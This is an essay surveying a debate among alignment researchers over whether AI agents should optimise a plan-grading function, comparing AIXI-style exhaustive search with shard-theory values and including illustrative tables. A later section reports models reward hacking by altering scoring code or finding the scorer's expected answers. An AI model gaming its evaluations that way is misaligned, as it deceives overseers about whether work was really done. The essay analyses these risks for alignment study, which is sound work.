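Quantilisers, pessimistic agents and sealed rooms all use a function that scores plans, but limit the damage its errors can do. Turner thinks designers should not start from such a function. He accepts that one safe for AIXI to maximise might exist, but argues that using it would commit designers to judging every plan the agent could come up with, which he calls "a crazy commitment". His critics mostly agree that an exhaustive search finds a scoring function's errors, but they doubt that a useful agent can do without such a function, or that the agents Turner prefers would be any safer.

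### Two children

Turner explains his case with a parable about a boy who has been goofing off at school. His mother can change what he cares about. If she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, he becomes *value-child*. If she makes him care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, he becomes *evaluation-child*.

At first Evaluation-child and Value-child behave alike. Evaluation-child chooses plans by how highly his mental model of his mother rates them, and it rates homework highly. Then he realises that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher, and that his model of her rates plans slightly higher if they keep him near the gym. So he works a little less and spends more time there. As he gets cleverer, he finds bigger flaws in the model, and he ends up drawing a scribble that it rates at 10 million. Value-child has no reason to draw the scribble,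 because drawing it isn't hard work.

Turner makes the same point using two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. Their goals differ, but he expects that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. He expects that an agent whose goal is a high *estimate* of how many diamonds it will make would not make them. He sees raising the estimate as a different goal from making diamonds, not a slightly inaccurate version of it. The two goals favour similar plans, in his view, only while the agent is too weak to find better ways of raising the estimate.

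Turner puts the chance of a secure grader at about 5 per cent, or about 10 per cent if the grader is reasonably smarter than the agent. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

### Planners and graders at cross purposes

Turner thinks that optimising for a grader goes against how values usually seem to work. He also thinks it breaks Yudkowsky's *non-adversarial principle*, a design rule against building computations that search for ways to harm their designers. Such a computation wastes computing power even if it never succeeds. Turner sees this fault in any agent that combines a planner with a grader. The planner searches for the highest grade, including grades it can get by exploiting the grader's errors, so the grader has to use computing power to guard against this.

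Turner thinks argmax has the same fault even when a single mind both searches for plans and judges them. If he compared all possible plans by his own judgement, he would have to think through the ideas best suited to terrifying or persuading him without overrating any of them, and it would be wiser not to think about them.

He therefore wants researchers to give up several families of proposals. One is an AI that aims for its overseer's approval, if its possible actions are as rich as a few paragraphs of English. He expects the problem to be mild if the set of actions is small. Another is an AI that aims for whatever plan an idealised, simulated humanity would rate most highly.

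Turner makes an exception for an AI that works out which program wise and altruistic designers would recommend, runs that program and shuts itself down. A reader answered that the simulated humanity could get the same result by grading plans, giving 1 to "run that program, then shut down" and 0 to everything else, just by comparing the text. Turner agreed that this would work if comparing text were enough. But he suspects that the simulated people would also have to understand the agent's situation, to make sure the plan wouldn't run something dangerous in another programming language. So his objection weakens when grading takes no judgement, as with the plan of chewing bubble gum.

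### Values that need not be exact

Turner's alternative comes from *shard theory*, an account of motivation that he developed with Quintin Pope. It describes a value as a collection of influences on a person's decisions, each formed by past rewards and active in certain situations. Someone who likes sweets might have thousands of these influences, including one that makes him reach for a sweet he can see, another that makes him plan to get some when he is hungry, and a third that makes his mouth water when he hears the word.

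A person who likes sweets because of several influences still likes them if one of those influences disappears. With AIXI, by contrast, raising the utility function's score for a single bad plan can change which plan AIXI chooses. Turner also describes two pupils, one who cares a bit more about grades and one who cares a bit more about learning. The first may study test-taking tricks and the second may forget a quiz, but both will probably do well at school.

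A value can fail badly in some situations without doing much harm. Turner imagines a man who is kind to his wife except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself and starts out somewhere else, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the impulse.

On this view, maximising a value makes no sense. A rule such as "pick up the sweet in front of you" has no score, so a planner cannot find an input that makes the score absurdly high. The values direct the search instead of serving as its target. If minds work this way, they really do differ from AIXI, but Turner calls his account of value-child's thinking speculative.

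### Whether an agent would avoid fooling itself

In that account, value-child arrives at school and his friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in his maths lesson, so he makes an excuse and walks away to control what he thinks about later. Turner expects intelligent agents to treat dangerous plans the same way. An agent that wants diamonds can predict that studying a manipulative superintelligence in detail would leave it deceived and short of diamonds, so it thinks about better ways to make diamonds instead.

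One commenter argued that an argmax agent considers what would happen if it carried out plan X, but never what would happen if it chose its plans by method Y. If it did, the commenter said, it would see that listing every plan and taking the top-rated one tends to select a plan it has overrated.

Vivek Hebbar, another alignment researcher, set this out more formally. In his version, the agent's evaluator is an attempt to approximate some ideal utility function. When the evaluator rates the plan "search very widely and do whatever the evaluator rates highest", it can predict that the search would probably select a plan it overrates. It therefore gives the wide search a low rating, and the agent doesn't search that widely.

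The balcony device shows how such an agent might decide how far to search. Suppose the agent draws plans at random. A few are worthless but fool its evaluator, so they score higher than every plan that doesn't. The numbers are invented.

| Plans considered | Value of the best honest plan | Expected value if one plan in a million fools the evaluator | Expected value if one in a thousand does |
|---|---|---|---|
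| 10 | 70 | 70.0 | 69.3 |
| 1,000 | 85 | 84.9 | 31.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 95 | 34.9 | 0.0 |

The device should consider about a thousand plans if one in a million is a fooling plan, but only about ten if one in a thousand is. AIXI cannot choose how many plans to consider, because its formula fixes the search in advance and contains no better standard for judging plans than its own utility function.

The device also needs a good estimate of how common the fooling plans are. If it estimates the rate at one in a million when the true rate is one in a thousand, it will consider a thousand plans and have a 63 per cent chance of choosing a worthless one.

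Value-child can make mistakes of this sort too. A reader suggested that he might learn some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, and die when a friend performs the operation. Turner agreed that this could happen, and that one of a person's values can lead him to misjudge what would serve the others, as when somebody who wants a golden laptop persuades himself that buying it would help the economy. Turner claims only that value-child isn't looking for such errors, which should make them rarer, though a single error could still kill value-child.

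### What if the values are slightly wrong?

Shah mainly objects that Turner lists the dangers of one design without doing the same for its rival. Any useful AI has to choose actions that are strongly selected for something. In nearly every promising proposal, people supply the information about what is good, and that information can be distorted on its way into the AI. The mother may end up with *almost-value-child*, who values challenging work. He enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He is pursuing the wrong value with all his ability, though he isn't deceiving anyone.

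Turner replies that an agent's values don't have to be perfect, since it can lose one influence among thousands and behave much as before. Shah answers that he is worried about wrong influences rather than missing ones. For example, trainers might reward an AI for thoughts about making pretty, transparent rocks because those thoughts led it to produce diamonds, and the AI might later fill the universe with clear quartz instead.

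In another of Shah's examples, an AI actually values diamonds and runs fleets of diamond factories. It thinks of a process that saves energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. At that scale even a saving of 0.001 per cent is large, so the AI has to work out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. In searching for efficiency, it therefore also tests its concept of diamond for weak points, much as evaluation-child tests his mother.

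Turner's argument about avoiding self-deception covers only some of these cases. An AI has a reason to avoid a plan that would deceive it, because the plan would leave it with fewer diamonds by its own standard. But if its concept of diamond includes quartz, making quartz gives it more of what it wants, and reflecting on that goal gives it no reason to stop.

Turner accepts that bad values can be fatal, writing that "if you give value-child bad values, he will kill you", but he denies that every difference in values has this result. For example, a child who likes mocha is not searching for ways to exploit a parent who prefers latte.

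### Whether AIXI works against itself

Shah also rejects the idea that grader-optimisation is self-defeating. AIXI gets its reward from outside and succeeds by its own standard when that reward is higher, so it would gain nothing by dropping its grader. The grader's verdicts could only be mistaken by some other standard, and AIXI doesn't have one.

This seems right, since an agent that wants only high scores may be dangerous to other people but isn't confused. Turner replied that he meant cross purposes between the AI and the people who built it. Shah answered that an AI with values of its own has the same problem. Its designers try to make those values match theirs as closely as possible, while the AI searches for whatever scores highest by the values it actually got. Some conflict of this kind arises whenever one party delegates to another.

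A third participant suggested that designers always risk a gap between the goal they want and the goal the AI learns, and that a grader adds a second gap, between diamonds and a good evaluation of diamonds. Shah replied that the size of the gaps matters more than their number. He expects the second to be close to zero once designers have dealt with the first, because both need the same tools. If trainers can't tell when an AI has put a picture of diamonds in front of the camera, they will reward it for the picture, and it will learn to value pictures.

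Turner eventually guessed how the two of them would rate the difficulty of each approach.

| Task | Turner | Shah, as Turner sees him |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an agent to optimise for a grader | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Getting an agent to act on values of its own | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Choosing a grader that leads to good results | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Choosing values that lead to good results | Hard | Hard |

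On this account, even Shah thinks choosing a good grader is the harder of the two choices. The two researchers disagree mostly about how much harder the grader approach is overall, and neither offered measurements.

Shah and Turner also disagree about what follows for research. Shah would still work on having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge, and on understanding a network's internal workings. These methods help trainers notice when an AI has picked up a subtly wrong value, whichever design they prefer. Turner thinks that researchers who keep the grader picture will waste a lot of time trying to build graders that nobody can exploit. He would be stunned if giving up that picture left the best research priorities unchanged.

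### Where grader-optimisation begins

The dispute is hard to settle partly because Turner has no precise definition of a grader-optimiser. He wrote a rough program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five changes to it, predicts what each would lead to, and accepts the first that raises the output of a module called the diamond shard. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement.

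Shah said this looked like an ordinary goal-seeking program, and asked why it didn't count as grader-optimisation. Turner answered that it would if the program were trying to get a strong response from the diamond shard instead of diamonds, which would also change the plans it generates. He admitted that none of the several definitions of grader-optimisation he had tried was good enough. Shah replied that without one he couldn't say which step of the argument he rejected.

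Another commenter distinguished two meanings of "optimising for a grader". One is acting on an inner evaluation, as nearly everybody does when they do what feels like a good idea. The other is working out how to have that feeling as strongly as possible, which only a hedonist spends his time doing. Turner said he found nothing to disagree with in this.

The distinction between valuing something and valuing one's own evaluation of it matters for people but gives little protection under exhaustive search. If AIXI's utility function counts diamonds in its model of the world, AIXI isn't thinking about its own evaluations, but it still picks the plan with the highest total of real merit plus evaluation error. Value-child would do the same if he compared every possible plan by how much hard work he thought it involved. His good motives keep him safe only as long as he searches a small part of the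 space of plans and avoids the dangerous parts.

### Competition and self-deception

Wei Dai questioned whether a developer could search so little and stay competitive. If two AIs have the same resources and only one uses argmax, or approximates it as well as it can, he expects that one to win a fair competition. It would therefore be better if alignment did not require giving up argmax.

Turner called this "exactly backwards". He thinks an argmax agent wastes effort defending itself against its own search, and that an agent trying to win with limited resources wouldn't be so foolish. His argument works well against literal argmax, which no real computer can carry out, but it is weaker against an agent that merely searches more widely than its rivals. In the table for the balcony device, a device that allows for its evaluator being wrong about one plan in a million does best by considering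 a thousand plans, for an expected value of 84.9. A rival whose evaluator makes no such errors could consider a million plans and get 95. Competition would then reward people for building better evaluators, which Turner wants them to stop trying to do.

Dai also pointed out that people already plan the way Turner recommends, and still fall for scams, join cults and invent crazy ideologies. Turner blamed most of this on other people who design ideas to win converts. Dai answered that many strange religions and philosophies came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. Turner said this had raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are, but didn't affect his case against brute-force search.

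Dai then asked how much searching a powerful AI would have to do. Turner had said that he usually considers at most three plans per decision. But an AI as capable as a whole human society might need to search as much as that society does, and societies regularly come across dangerous ideas. It might also explore ideas unlike any that people have had, and dangerous ones could be more common among them. Shah adds that considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because the plans aren't random and the process that produced them has already done most of the selecting.

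Dai compared the problem to charitable grant-making. Funders receive many proposals, some written to exploit the way they judge, and they respond by improving their judgement rather than concluding that grant-making is doomed. Turner replied that funders cannot avoid ambitious applicants, but AI designers can choose whether to create an agent with that ambition. This is a fair distinction, though it helps only if an agent without that ambition can do the same work. Dai would prefer to work out what correct reasoning is, so that people and AI systems could safely consider any plan, or at least know which ones are dangerous to think about.

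### Whether planning can do without a grader

Another commenter thought Turner was avoiding the problem, because telling people not to build systems that search for high-scoring plans works only if planning turns out not to be very useful or if everybody can be persuaded to avoid it. Otherwise, somebody has to find out how to plan safely. Turner answered that agents can plan as much as they like, as long as their goal isn't a high grade.

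Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, argues that some tasks can only be done by optimising against a learnt reward function. Where an AI can't learn enough by copying people or by practising against itself millions of times, it has to plan with a model of the world. The futures it imagines provide no true reward, so it has to score them with a reward function it has learnt. Millidge isn't sure that such an agent would be hard to align. He sees Goodhart's law as the main threat, and gives programs that play the board game Go as an example of systems that people can align perfectly.

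Direct optimisation can be harmless when the score is exact, as in Go, where the rules determine who has won. A learnt reward function for running a hospital would be an estimate, so the success of Go programs is little evidence that optimising it would be safe. Turner similarly argues that a position in the computer game Dota 2 is far less likely to manipulate the person grading it than a real-world situation, which could play on that person's fears and desires.

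One commenter was more hopeful about small errors in a utility function. He argued that predictions about the distant future are so uncertain that agents with different goals all end up planning to keep their options open and increase their influence. Slightly different utility functions would then lead to nearly the same behaviour. Even if he is right, this isn't very reassuring for people, because an agent that gathers influence can take it from them.

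### Why study an agent that nobody can build

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, regards AIXI as brute-force search rather than intelligence. On that view, the interesting question about a mind is how it gets good results without trying everything, which AIXI does not explain. A result about an agent that tries everything might therefore have very little relevance to intelligent machines.

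Yudkowsky defends the study of agents with unlimited computing power by pointing to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly if it had time to search every line of play to the end. It took another 47 years for a computer to beat the world champion in a match, and that machine needed many ideas that Shannon's ideal program didn't. But Yudkowsky argues that someone who can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power doesn't yet understand it. His diamond maximiser is a problem of this kind.

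Turner thinks the method can mislead researchers. Yudkowsky simplified the diamond puzzle by assuming an agent that doesn't reflect on its own thinking. But if agents stay safe by predicting which thoughts would fool them, that assumption rules out the solution. Researchers would then keep trying to build more complicated graders for a problem that the assumption had made unsolvable.

This is a serious objection to using AIXI as a model for building an agent, but a weaker objection to using it as a test case. If reflection is what makes an agent safe, then comparing AIXI with a reflective agent should show which failures reflection prevents. Reflection wouldn't stop an AI from making quartz, for example.

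Wyeth defends AIXI on similar grounds. He once claimed to have an answer to nearly every criticism of it, but now calls that a drastic overstatement. He thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but too informal. AIXI's critics usually accept that it is an excellent model of superintelligence in a restricted setting. If it breaks down in cases that matter for alignment, the mathematical details should show what the difficulty is and when it arises. He compares this to how computer scientists who study the limits of computation turn obstacles into theorems.

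Wyeth also thinks critics hold AIXI to a standard that its rivals don't meet. Many people expect agents based on language models to reach human-level intelligence soon, although the standard way of training these models doesn't address how an agent fits into its own world. He sees AIXI as a limit that practical systems might approach, and doesn't expect it to explain everything about them.

*From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, relies on AIXI even less, using it only as an upper bound on a measure of intelligence. The bound can be correct even if every real system works quite differently. An agent could come close to AIXI's score after considering a tiny fraction of the possible plans, just as a chess program can play superbly without searching to the end of the game. So a high score is not evidence that a system chooses in anything like the way AIXI does, or that it has the particular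 dangers that come with choosing that way.

### Evidence from trained systems

Turner later reread one of his essays and still considered it a useful insight into how some agents think. He said it sometimes applied to people and might eventually apply to language-model agents if developers trained or prompted them to pursue goals. Such agents now exist, and some cheat to get higher scores.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that several leading models had cheated on its tests, for example by changing the code that scored them or by finding the answer that the scorer would compare with theirs.

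This is a reason to doubt that training will reliably produce value-child. It fits Turner's warning about agents that pursue evaluations, but it fits Shah's warning at least as well, since training apparently left these systems with an aim that their developers didn't want.

METR's report doesn't show a system comparing all plans. No computer could check every possible sequence of actions in a long task, so these models must have found their shortcuts after considering very few of them. A model may cheat because cheating was its first workable idea, or because similar shortcuts earned rewards in training. Showing that a system does anything like argmax would require evidence that it generates many alternatives and consistently takes the one with the highest score. A high rate of cheating isn't enough, because a habit could produce it too.

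The scorers in these cases were also part of the tests, outside the agents, while Turner's argument is about a grader that an agent uses in its own planning. An agent can take an interest in an outside scorer for many reasons, including because it believes that understanding the test better will help it do the task.

### The facts in dispute

Several of these disagreements come down to facts that nobody has yet established.

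- **Can a grader stay ahead of a planner?** Turner doubts it even when the grader is reasonably smarter. Shah expects that a grader with access to the agent's reasoning and training history could be good enough. Researchers could test this by training planners to defeat graders with different amounts of extra intelligence and information.
- **How common are plans that fool a careful agent?** Turner's agent is fairly safe if they are very rare among the plans it would naturally consider. Dai suspects that they are common enough for a powerful AI to come across them often.
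- **What does training put into an agent?** Turner thinks that rewarding a model for collecting diamonds could plausibly make it value diamonds. Shah thinks that it could just as well end up valuing pictures of diamonds or clear quartz, and that a capable agent would pursue the wrong value just as hard.
- **How much ability does an agent lose by searching less?** If a well-directed search of a few plans does nearly as well as a very wide one, developers can give up the wide search at little cost. If it doesn't, competition will push them towards wider searches.
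- **Do AI systems come to resemble AIXI as they improve?** The founders of AIXI Labs expect this of agents trained to work over long horizons. Turner expects intelligent agents to move away from exhaustive search, because they can predict that it would fool them.
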